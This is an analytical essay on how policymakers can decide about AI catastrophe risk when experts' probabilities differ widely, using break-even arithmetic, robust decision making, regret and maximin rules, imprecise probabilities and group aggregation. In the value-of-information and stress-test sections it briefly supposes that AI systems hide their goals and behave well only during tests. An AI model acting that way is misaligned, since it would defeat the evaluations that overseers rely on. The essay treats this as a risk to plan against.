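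A bare label such as "5%, low confidence" is much less useful. Some readers will take low confidence as a reason to ignore the risk, although an estimate of 5% has much more room to rise than to fall. The label can also sound like a judgment of the analyst. Wilson and colleagues stress that strength of knowledge is different from the quality of an assessment, since a careful study of a poorly understood danger should still report that knowledge of it is weak.

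| Format | What a minister learns that "5%" leaves out | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion | How far informed people disagree | What the adviser thinks |
| Forecast of own later view | Whether research could change the decision | Whether the adviser judges this well |
| Credal set | Which choices look good at every permissible probability | What to do when the probabilities favour different choices |
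| Belief and plausibility | Whether a low number reflects reassuring evidence or hardly any evidence | An agreed way back to a probability |
| Likelihood and confidence | How good the evidence is | Which way the estimate might move, unless the analyst adds it |

For most purposes, an organiser should ask each expert for one probability, the evidence for and against, and a forecast of how much a specific piece of research would change the estimate. An expert who won't give one number should be allowed to give a range, as long as the record shows whether it is a forecast of the expert's later view or a credal set. If the adviser's 1% to 20% is a forecast, the minister can ask for the average and use it in a cost-benefit calculation today. If it is a credal set, it has no average, and the minister has to check whether the same choice is best at both 1% and 20%.

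## Finding out whether a decision depends on the disputed number

Checking whether the same choice is best at both 1% and 20% often takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L, and a measure costing c would remove a fraction r of the probability. The expected loss is pL without the measure and (1 − r)pL with it. The measure therefore saves rpL on average, and it is worth its cost if

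p > c/(rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, at which adopting the measure is as good as not adopting it. A minister can calculate this probability without knowing p, and then only needs to check whether each adviser's estimate is above or below it.

### Measures that both camps would choose

In this example, the loss is 1,000 units, and each of three measures would remove a tenth of the risk. The table compares the measures' break-even probabilities with the final medians from the 2023 collaboration.

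| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | Sceptical group (0.12%) | Concerned group (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | Adopt | Adopt |
| 1 | 1% | Reject | Adopt |
| 30 | 30% | Reject | Reject |

Although their estimates are far apart, the groups disagree only about the measure that costs 1. Both would adopt anything that costs less than 0.12 and reject anything that costs more than 20. They would disagree about the wide range of costs in between, but a minister with a long list of proposals can still approve the cheapest and reject the most expensive without resolving the disagreement about AI.

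The calculation also needs a value for the loss. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that US agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $3,400 trillion. A $1 billion programme that removed a thousandth of the risk of losing them all would break even if that risk were about 0.03%, so even the sceptical group should favour it. Counting people in other countries or future generations would lower the break-even probability further.

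### When people dispute the effect

These calculations assume that everyone agrees on r, the fraction of the risk that the measure would remove, but people often disagree about r as much as about p. Suppose a sceptic puts p at 0.12% and thinks a testing rule would remove 10% of the risk. A worried researcher puts p at 20% but thinks the rule would remove only 0.04% of the risk, because he expects dangerous AI to pass the tests. The rule saves 0.12 by the sceptic's figures and 0.08 by the researcher's, so if it costs 0.1, the sceptic should support it and the researcher should oppose it.

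They may even disagree about whether a measure raises or lowers the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that restricting AI development would probably add to the risk. If they are right, r is negative and restrictions have no break-even probability, because restrictions do more harm the higher p is. Someone who sees a 60% chance that a restriction removes a tenth of the risk, and a 40% chance that it adds a tenth, should use the average effect, a 2% reduction. At a cost of 0.1, the break-even probability then rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, and one of the two camps that would have adopted the measure now rejects it.

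A slowdown in the United States might add to the risk by letting less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes a common version of this worry. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and research. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the gap might not shrink. Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

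### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wants to use the time to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

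The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran the delay through its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the company's research continues while pretraining is delayed.

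Suppose that each extra year of preparation would remove a tenth of the risk, and that the delay does 0.01 units of harm on the scale where catastrophe does 1,000. If the delay adds a full six weeks of preparation, it removes about 1.2% of the risk and is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.09%, so both groups should support it. If it adds only two and a half days, it removes about 0.07% of the risk and the probability must be above 1.5%, so the sceptical group should oppose it.

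The estimate of two to three days counts only one way the delay could help. Anthropic could also use the six weeks to fix a security weakness or a flaw in how it trains its models, which would make the next model safer whenever it arrives. The estimate also depends on the group's view that AI will soon greatly speed up AI research. Naam disputes this view, using data on how AI performs in real work.

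Amodei also proposed a longer-lasting measure, under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland gives the median delays that the model projects:

| Wait before using each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
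| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate when AI would become superintelligent. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay this by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They explain that research continues during each wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. They point out that these delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had argued could greatly reduce the risk.

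Amodei and Lifland both take the danger seriously, so agreeing on p would not end their dispute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. A funder choosing between their plans would learn more from an estimate of how much risk each plan removes than from another estimate of the total risk.

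### What a test is worth to each side

A decision-maker can sometimes gather evidence before choosing. The value of that information is how much better the expected result is when they choose after seeing the evidence instead of before. Evidence that could not change the choice has no value for the decision, even if it would greatly change people's beliefs.

Consider the measure that costs 1 and removes a tenth of the risk, and suppose researchers offer a test of whether AI systems hide their goals. Both sides accept that the test gives a warning 80% of the time if catastrophe is coming and 2% of the time if it isn't.

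| | Sceptic | Concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe before the test | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of a warning | 2.1% | 17.6% |
| Probability after a warning | 4.6% | 91% |
| Probability after no warning | 0.02% | 4.9% |

The measure breaks even at 1%. The concerned participant's estimate would be above 1% after either test result, so they would adopt the measure anyway and should pay nothing for the test. The sceptic would reject the measure today but adopt it after a warning, when it would save about 4.6 for a cost of 1, a net gain of 3.6. The sceptic gives a warning a 2.1% chance, so the test is worth 0.021 × 3.6, or about 0.075, to them, and they should buy it if it costs 0.01.

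The test would move the concerned participant's estimate from 20% to either 91% or 4.9%. That makes it extremely informative by the measures of belief change the Forecasting Research Institute used, but it has no value for this decision.

The positions reverse for a more expensive measure. If it costs 10, it breaks even at 10%, and the sceptic would reject it even after a warning. The concerned participant would adopt it today but drop it if there was no warning. Dropping it would save 10 and give up a benefit of about 4.9. Since the chance of no warning is 82%, the test is worth about 4.2 to them. An organiser who wants both camps to help pay for research should therefore say which decision the research is meant to inform.

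A test can also give the camps something to agree on. After a warning, both would adopt the measure that costs 1, so they could agree now to adopt it if a warning comes, and argue only about whether to adopt it sooner.

### Looking for the conditions in which a policy fails

Break-even analysis works well when only one or two numbers are in dispute. For decisions with many uncertain inputs, Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making. As Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, explain, it is meant for a future that is hard to predict, and it does not start from a best estimate. An analysis has four steps:

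1. List the options and the uncertain factors, and decide what would count as failure.
2. Run each option through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. Search the results for the conditions that best separate the failures from the successes.
4. Redesign the option to cope with those conditions, and run it again.

Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, calls this stress testing. A small example uses the measure that costs 1 and varies both the probability of catastrophe and the share of that probability that the measure removes. In two of the six cases, the measure makes catastrophe slightly more likely. The redesigned policy is to buy the test for 0.01 and adopt the measure only if it gives a warning. The last two columns give the average net benefit.

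| Probability of catastrophe | Share of risk removed | Adopt now | Adopt only after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 10% | −0.88 | +0.07 |
| 0.12% | 1% | −0.99 | −0.02 |
| 0.12% | −1% | −1.01 | −0.04 |
| 20% | 10% | +19 | +15.8 |
| 20% | 1% | +1 | +1.4 |
| 20% | −1% | −3 | −1.8 |

Immediate adoption of the measure fails whenever the risk is low or the measure backfires. The redesigned policy does better in five of the six cases, and any losses at the low probability are very small. In the sixth case, where the risk is high and the measure works well, the redesigned policy does worse because it gives up the measure's benefit when the test misses the danger.

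To stress-test the redesign, suppose dangerous systems learn to behave well during tests, so that the test catches only 10% of them. If the risk is 20% and the measure removes a tenth of it, the benefit of waiting for a warning falls from 15.8 to about 2, while adopting the measure now is still worth 19. So the camps should look closely at whether systems can fool the test and whether a warning would come early enough to act on.

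In 2012, the US Bureau of Reclamation and RAND completed a much larger analysis for the Colorado River. They simulated its reservoirs under thousands of combinations of river flow, demand for water and operating rules. Under the existing plan, Lake Mead tended to fall too low when the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year, roughly the average of the previous century, and there was also an eight-year drought with a flow of less than 13 million a year. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) They then tested packages of conservation, reuse and new supplies, which reduced the number of simulated futures in which the system failed, but no package prevented failure in all of them.

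The planners could learn what the existing plan was vulnerable to without agreeing on how climate change would affect the river. But to decide how much to spend on protection, they still had to judge how likely such dry conditions were. Lempert and other researchers had to make a similar judgment in a study of flood protection at the Port of Los Angeles. They first identified the conditions in which strengthening the port against extreme sea-level rise would pass a cost-benefit test, then asked whether those conditions were likely enough to justify the investment. An ordinary analysis that started with probabilities led to similar recommendations.

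Two LessWrong essays, *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* and *Rebooting AI governance*, propose using these methods for AI policy, but neither presents a completed analysis. The first suggests generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that do well in almost all of them. Water planners can test their models against a century of river records, but nobody has comparable data on how governments, companies and advanced AI would affect one another. An analyst could start by running the proposed waiting periods through several rival models of AI progress, including one in which progress is as slow as Naam's data suggest.

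### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

In terms of the formula, the kind of policy that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend has a benefit b that doesn't depend on preventing a catastrophe. It is worth adopting if

p > (c − b)/(rL)

If b is larger than c, the right-hand side is negative, and the policy is worth adopting whatever the value of p, even zero, as long as it doesn't increase the risk. Requiring AI companies to protect their models from theft might qualify, because it would also prevent ordinary industrial espionage.

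Such a policy may also help if the risk is high, as one commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay wanted, but not help enough. Suppose it has no net cost and removes 1% of the risk. Someone who starts at 20% would then be at 19.8%, still far above the 1% break-even for the measure that costs 1, so they should want that measure as well. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that measure if it restricted AI development, but their reason is a claim about r, and a government should ask for evidence for that claim just as it would for a claim that the measure works.

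Another commenter argued that any estimate of r needs a baseline. Scientists can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect one. AI has no clear equivalent, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a useful product. But a government can compare two specific sets of rules without knowing what would happen if nobody did anything about safety, so the commenter went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

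### How much to spend

A government that has decided to act also has to decide how much to spend. Jones treats this as an ordinary economic problem. People give up some consumption each year for a decade, and this lowers a single risk of extinction at the end of it. His baseline assumptions are:

- The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and money could remove at most half of it.
- Spending a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part.
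- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption.
- The welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

With these inputs, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of national income every year, because 1% of $10 million is $100,000, more than the average American's share of a year's national income. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its income during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

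| Change to one input | Best annual spending, share of national income |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money could remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's income removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A year's income removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
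| One future generation counts, as large as the present one | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the best amount to spend, because less money is needed. But if spending is ineffective enough, or the risk small enough, the best amount is zero. Jones ran 10 million simulations in which the inputs varied at random, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of national income, but it was zero in 33.1% of the simulations.

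Under the baseline assumptions, Jones's equation implies that spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 0.24%. The sceptical group's estimate of 0.12% would therefore justify no spending, while the concerned group's estimate of 20% would justify spending about 46% of national income. These calculations treat the groups' estimates for the period up to 2100 as if all the risk came within the decade, which overstates how much either group should spend. If one future generation also counts, the threshold falls to about 0.06%, and even the sceptics' estimate would justify spending about 7% of national income. Two sceptics with the same risk estimate could therefore disagree about a large budget if only one of them cares about future people.

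The weakest input is how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk. Jones tries a wide range of values but has no data on it. Very large budgets would also have to pay for researchers and projects that don't yet exist. The results give good reason to think that a risk near 1% would justify much more than a token effort, but they don't reliably show how large the budget should be.

Economists can calculate a break-even probability for developing AI. Jones (2025) considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Someone whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their income should accept a risk of up to 33%. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster as people get richer, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less. If the AI would also halve death rates by curing diseases, the acceptable risk for the most cautious people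 in the calculation rises to about 25%. This is because someone who cares only about their own survival compares the risk of dying from AI with the risk of dying from diseases such as cancer. The concerned group's estimate of 20% is between 2% and 25%, so whether its members should want the technology depends on what they think it would cure and how much they care about people not yet born.

### Numerical limits on risk

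A regulator could also set a limit in advance. American nuclear regulators, for example, use a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines a system for AI in which developers model the risk from their systems, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits that society has chosen. The paper leaves the choice of limits to policymakers.

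A regulator that sets a fixed limit on catastrophic risk calculates a break-even probability once and applies it to many models. If a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as releasing a model would do good, the release is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of catastrophe by less than 0.1 percentage points. A fixed limit saves the regulator from weighing benefits every time, but it will be too strict for an unusually valuable model and too lenient for one with little value.

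Applying such a limit requires estimates that hardly anyone has tried to make. The figures of 0.12% and 20% cover all AI systems up to 2100, while a regulator needs to know how much risk one model adds. The estimate also has to be precise enough to show whether that risk is above or below the limit. If the best estimate is 0.03% but could be ten times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.003% to 0.3%, which is too wide a range to settle whether a model meets a 0.1% limit. Errors that large are realistic, since SaferAI's human and simulated experts sometimes differed more than tenfold on how much AI adds to the risk from ransomware. The regulator therefore has to say whether the best estimate or the top of the range must be within the limit. If it is the top of the range, a developer whose estimate could be ten times too low needs a best estimate of 0.01% or less.

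AI companies have mostly avoided these problems by describing abilities instead of risks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level, for instance, covers a model that can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Meta starts from outcomes, such as widespread losses from automated fraud, but also gives no probability. Magic uses a number, a tenfold fall in the cost of finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure, but it measures how much the model helps an attacker, not how likely an attack is.

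Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds and propose estimating the risk with Bayesian networks. Each factor in such a network, such as how convincing an AI's fraudulent emails are, has a probability that depends on the factors that influence it. When analysts learn something about one part, they can update the whole network. Touzet and colleagues likewise treat a model's test scores as one input to a risk estimate, which must also cover who would misuse the model, against whom, and how much harm would follow.

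Until such estimates are more reliable, thresholds based on a model's abilities have a practical advantage. A company can test whether its model can automate an attack, and sceptics and worried researchers can accept the same result. But the company still has to choose which safeguards the result should trigger, and expensive ones are justified only if the harm they would prevent is likely enough.

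## Choosing when the decision does depend on it

A break-even probability doesn't settle a decision when one camp's estimate is above it and the other's is below. Suppose a government can allow the development of a new generation of AI systems, require extra safeguards, or halt development. The table gives the loss from each option if the systems turn out to be dangerous and if they turn out to be safe. Halting does harm if the systems are safe because people go without a useful technology.

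| Option | Loss if dangerous | Loss if safe |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 |
| Add safeguards | 40 | 5 |
| Halt | 10 | 35 |

### Expected loss

If p is the probability that the systems are dangerous, the expected losses are

Proceed: 100p

Add safeguards: 40p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 35p

Halt: 10p + 35(1 − p) = 35 − 25p

Proceeding has the lowest expected loss if p is below 7.7%, safeguards if p is between 7.7% and 50%, and halting if p is higher. If we use the final medians from the 2023 collaboration as estimates of p, the sceptical group (0.12%) should want to proceed and the concerned group (20%) should want safeguards. If an analyst pools the two estimates, the policy depends on the formula, even if the analyst chose it for technical reasons. The linear pool (10.1%) favours safeguards, and the geometric mean of the odds (1.7%) favours proceeding.

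The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known defence of minimising expected loss in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, revised from the 1954 edition). He starts from seven conditions on a person's preferences. One is the sure-thing principle: if you would choose an option after learning that an event had happened, and also after learning that it hadn't, you should choose it without knowing. Anyone who meets all seven conditions acts as if they gave every event a probability and chose the option with the best average result. But people with very different probabilities can all meet them, so a minister can't use the conditions to choose between 10.1% and 1.7%.

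Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, uses six bets on a coin to illustrate the difficulty. We know only that the coin's probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet is best if that probability is below 40%, another if it is between 40% and 67%, and a third if it is above 67%. Picking a probability arbitrarily from the range therefore makes the choice among these three bets arbitrary too.

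### Choosing without probabilities

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. In the example, the worst loss is 100 from proceeding, 40 from safeguards and 35 from halting, so the government halts. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) quotes Wald's view that the rule seems reasonable when the probabilities don't exist or the person choosing doesn't know them. According to Savage, Wald's fullest justification for the rule was that it might appeal to some people.

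The main objection is that the rule ignores how likely the two worlds are. The government would halt even if everyone agreed that the chance of danger was one in a billion.

Savage also showed that Wald's rule can make evidence worthless. In his example, a man must decide whether to use a ladder that might be defective. If he throws it away and buys another, he loses 1 whether or not it was defective. If he uses it, he loses 10 if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. He can test it for free, but a test might miss a defect, so any plan to use the ladder after a good result has an expected loss of more than 1 if the ladder is defective. Under Wald's rule, he therefore throws the ladder away no matter how many tests it has passed.

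Savage instead proposed choosing the option whose greatest regret is smallest. An option's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss possible in the same world. (Savage called this difference "loss", and credited Wald with nearly arriving at the idea.) In the example, the smallest possible loss is 10 in the dangerous world and 0 in the safe one.

| Option | Regret if dangerous | Regret if safe | Greatest regret |
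|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Add safeguards | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Halt | 0 | 35 | 35 |

The government now chooses safeguards, and the man with the ladder also behaves more sensibly. Without a test, his greatest possible regret is 2 if he throws the ladder away and 9 if he uses it. Suppose a test gives the wrong answer 5% of the time and he uses the ladder only if the ladder passes. His expected regret is 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.1 if it is sound. Both are well below 2, so he should take the test and act on the result.

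Savage defended the rule by imagining an argument with someone who claims to know better. A minister who has chosen safeguards can reply that this choice will never turn out more than 30 points worse than the best one, which is not true of proceeding. Savage thought this reply was persuasive only when the greatest regret was small compared with what the other options put at risk, and 30 on a scale of 100 is not very small. The rule also ignores probabilities, as Wald's does. Savage gave the example of an even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that petrol engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Betting against this was clearly sensible, but a person following the rule would toss a coin. In the preface to the second edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

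Another objection applies specifically to the regret rule. According to a lecture from the econometrics centre cemmap, Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954 that the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available, even if nobody would choose the third. Suppose an official adds a permanent ban to the government's list, with a loss of 0 in the dangerous world and 80 in the safe one. The smallest possible loss in the dangerous world falls from 10 to 0, so the greatest regret rises to 100 for proceeding and 40 for safeguards. It stays at 35 for halting and is 80 for the ban. The government therefore switches from safeguards to halting, although it has learned nothing new about either. Under this rule, whoever draws up the list can influence the choice by adding an option that is certain to be rejected.

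### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Suppose a government thinks p is between 0.12% and 20%. Wald's rule ignores this range, but Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the maximin rule that philosophers used to answer Elga's two bets, uses it by comparing each option's worst expected loss over the range. The worst expected loss is 20 for proceeding and 12 for safeguards, both when p is 20%, and 35 for halting, when p is 0.12%. The government therefore chooses safeguards, which have the smallest worst expected loss. If the range were 0% to 100%, the rule would be the same as Wald's and the government would halt.

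Gilboa and Schmeidler start from a two-urn version of Ellsberg's experiment, in which people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on. They explain this by supposing that people consider many probabilities possible for the second urn and judge each bet by the one that is worst for that bet. They prove that people act this way if their preferences satisfy a short list of conditions. The most distinctive is uncertainty aversion, which means that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much, because the mixture is a hedge.

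Elga's objection in the 2012 erratum also applies to this rule, because someone who follows it will sometimes pay to avoid information. They may also choose an option that isn't the best at any probability they consider possible. For example, one of Troffaes's six bets on a coin pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails. The rule selects this bet because its lowest expected gain is higher than any other bet's, but at every probability from 28% to 70%, some other bet has a higher expected gain.

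E-admissibility, the rule Levi proposed in *On Indeterminate Probabilities*, avoids this. A person keeps every option that is best at some permissible probability and rules out the rest. In the government's case, proceeding is best at the bottom of the range and safeguards are best at the top, so it keeps both. Halting is best only above 50%, so the government can rule it out. Levi reasons that if the evidence gives no grounds for preferring one permissible probability to another, it gives none for preferring one remaining option to another. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast E-admissibility with Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule and with maximality, a more permissive rule under which a person rules out an option only if a single rival beats it at every permissible probability. A person using maximality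 would therefore keep the bet that pays 2.35, since different rivals beat it at different probabilities.

The obvious objection to E-admissibility is that it leaves the minister with two options when the minister must choose one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Jon Williamson sees this as paralysis, while defenders reply that people sometimes have no good reason to rank their options and that a theory of belief should allow for this. Levi let people choose among the remaining options on other grounds, such as the worst possible loss. Comparing worst losses would favour safeguards, which lose at most 40, over proceeding, which could lose 100.

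| Rule | Proceed | Safeguards | Halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss at 1.7% | 1.7 | 5.6 | 34.6 | Proceed |
| Expected loss at 10.1% | 10.1 | 8.5 | 32.5 | Safeguards |
| Worst loss | 100 | 40 | 35 | Halt |
| Greatest regret | 90 | 30 | 35 | Safeguards |
| Worst expected loss, 0.12% to 20% | 20 | 12 | 35 | Safeguards |
| E-admissibility, 0.12% to 20% | Keep | Keep | Rule out | Proceed or safeguards |

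Safeguards do well under most of these rules because they are a compromise that is never disastrous. If the losses were different, another option could do better.

Both rules that use a range also depend on who sets its limits. If the lowest estimate stays at 0.12% and the highest the minister accepts is 5%, proceeding has the smallest worst expected loss. If the highest is 8%, safeguards do, and if it is 90%, halting does. A minister who uses this rule effectively lets the most worried person on the panel decide. Under E-admissibility, accepting a single estimate above 50%, such as Soares's 77%, would make halting admissible again, and the minister could no longer rule out any option.

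If the evidence is too weak to support one exact probability, it is probably also too weak to support exact upper and lower limits for a range. Savage thought an investigator should include every opinion that colleagues would consider reasonable and leave out those they would agree were absurd. This works when members of a field agree on what is absurd, but in the dispute about AI each side thinks the other is making the extraordinary claim.

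### Committees that share goals but not beliefs

A committee can choose without agreeing on a range if its members are willing to compare how much they would lose by choosing each option, according to each side's estimate. Savage proposed a rule for groups whose members value the results in the same way but disagree about how likely they are. A jury is the model, because the law determines what matters and jurors disagree only about the facts. Each member uses their own probabilities to calculate how much worse each option is than the one they think best. The group then chooses the option whose largest figure is smallest.

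| Extra expected loss | By the sceptics' estimate | By the concerned group's estimate | Larger figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Add safeguards | 4.9 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Halt | 34.8 | 18 | 34.8 |

The committee chooses safeguards, which nobody thinks are more than 4.9 worse than the best option. Savage's defence of minimising regret is stronger here than it was for a single government facing a possible regret of 30. Savage would also let the group choose by lottery. A 38% chance of proceeding and a 62% chance of safeguards would give each side an expected regret of about 3 by its own estimate. However, a government would have trouble explaining to voters why it had used a lottery to set AI policy.

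Savage called the rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because it makes no difference how many people hold an opinion. With three sceptics for every concerned participant, averaging everyone's figures would favour proceeding, at 2.0 against 3.7 for safeguards, but the committee would still choose safeguards under Savage's rule. Members can also gain by lying. In this example, the committee chooses safeguards whenever the concerned group reports more than about 15%, so a group that believed 10% would do better to report 20%.

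### When people also want different things

Committee members often disagree about what they want as well as about what will happen. Suppose two politicians are deciding whether to repeal a country's rules on AI. One hopes AI will transform society and thinks this is 80% likely after a repeal. The other dreads such a change but thinks it is only 10% likely, and expects the repeal to make ordinary software cheaper.

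| | Probability of transformation | Value of repeal if it happens | Value of repeal if it doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 80% | +10 | −5 | +7 |
| Sceptic | 10% | −20 | +5 | +2.5 |
| Average of the two | 45% | −5 | 0 | −2.25 |

Both politicians want the repeal. But a committee that averages their probabilities and their values, and then calculates the expected value, rejects it.

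Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* that no reasonable formula avoids this kind of conflict. They considered procedures that base the group's probabilities only on its members' probabilities, and its values only on its members' values. They also required the group to adopt any probabilities that all its members share, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. The only procedures that meet these requirements are dictatorial, meaning the group adopts one member's probabilities.

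One response, in Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021), is to weaken the last requirement to a minimal respect for unanimous preferences. A group can then act on expected values and update correctly on evidence, but only if it takes a weighted average of its members' values and combines their beliefs geometrically. The geometric mean of the two politicians' odds gives a 40% chance of transformation, and the committee still rejects the repeal they both want.

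Rejecting it may be the right result. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) describes a poor country that could build a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some of its people dislike their old way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to end that way of life. The others love that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience and change nothing important. An international organisation deciding whether to pay for the bridge can't accept both sets of reasons. Mongin calls their agreement spurious unanimity and concludes that it gives the organisation no reason to build.

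Such cases exist whenever two people disagree about whether an event is more likely than not and rank two results in opposite orders. Both will prefer a plan that gives each of them their favourite result if the outcome they think more likely occurs. Mongin also explains how this leads to the impossibility theorem, whose proof applies the unanimity requirement to at least one spurious case. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler showed that a group can average both beliefs and values if it has to respect unanimous preferences only where its members agree on the relevant probabilities.

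An outsider shouldn't always accept a probability that other people agree on. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball in private from an urn in which 1% of the balls are white and the rest are black, then put it back. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Suppose both answer 1%. Each must have drawn a white ball and thought it unlikely that the other had too. The observer should conclude that they drew two white balls, so the total is certain to be even, whereas averaging their answers would give 1%. If the two had heard each other's answers first, they would have corrected their own, so a minister should let advisers compare estimates before relying on their agreement.

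### Bets

Many useful agreements depend on the parties having different beliefs, so a rule against all such agreements would be too strict. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a more lenient test. An agreement counts as an improvement if everyone involved prefers it given their own beliefs, and if they would all still prefer it under at least one shared set of probabilities. Nobody has to hold those probabilities, and they don't have to lie between the parties' own, because everyone might be wrong.

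In one of their examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She thinks success is 90% likely but is unwilling to take the risk. Barry thinks success is only 30% likely, but he is willing to put up the $1 million for half the profit. The deal passes the test because both would want it if they shared Agnes's probability. In another example, Ann and Bill bet on the price of oil. The bet fails the test because no single probability gives both of them an expected gain.

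The politicians' repeal also fails the test. The enthusiast wants it only if transformation is more than 33% likely, and the sceptic only if it is less than 20% likely, so no single probability would make both of them want it. The test is easy to apply because we need to know what each person stands to gain or lose, but not what they believe.

The two sides of the AI dispute could easily find a bet that both would accept. For example, they could bet on the METR question from the 2023 collaboration, to which the concerned group's median answer was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%. A sceptic could agree to pay a concerned participant $90 if evaluators find the dangerous abilities by 2030 and to receive $10 if they don't. At those medians, the sceptic would expect to gain $9 and the concerned participant $15, but the bet only moves money from one to the other. No single probability gives both an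 expected gain, because the concerned participant needs it to be above 10% and the sceptic needs it to be below 10%.

A bet on catastrophe itself is harder to arrange, because anyone who bets on it can't collect if they win. The sceptic could instead pay the concerned participant $100 now and get back $110 at an agreed date if no catastrophe has happened. Ignoring interest, the sceptic profits on average if the probability of catastrophe by then is below about 9%, and the concerned participant profits if it is above that, so this bet also fails the test. Such bets may still be useful because they give people a reason to be careful about what they claim, but both sides accepting one doesn't show that it makes the pair better off.

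Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may also be too strict for people who don't have exact probabilities. Suppose one company will lose 10 if AI proves dangerous and another will lose 10 if it proves safe. Neither has any idea which is more likely, so each judges its position by the worst case. If they agree to split whatever loss occurs, each is sure to lose 5 instead of risking 10. Both want this agreement, but it fails the test because there is no single probability at which it lowers both companies' expected losses.

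### Promises to act on a warning sign

People who disagree about a danger can also agree on what to do if a particular warning sign appears. Savage imagined two people, Peter and Paul, who must jointly bet on which side has won a vote. Peter is certain that 55% voted in favour, and Paul is certain that 55% voted against. Before betting, they can look at a random sample of 1,001 ballots. They can agree to bet on whichever side has the majority in the sample, because each thinks there is only about a 0.08% chance that it will mislead them. But neither will change his mind when he sees the sample, so one of them will then expect the agreed bet to lose and will have a strong reason to back out if he still can.

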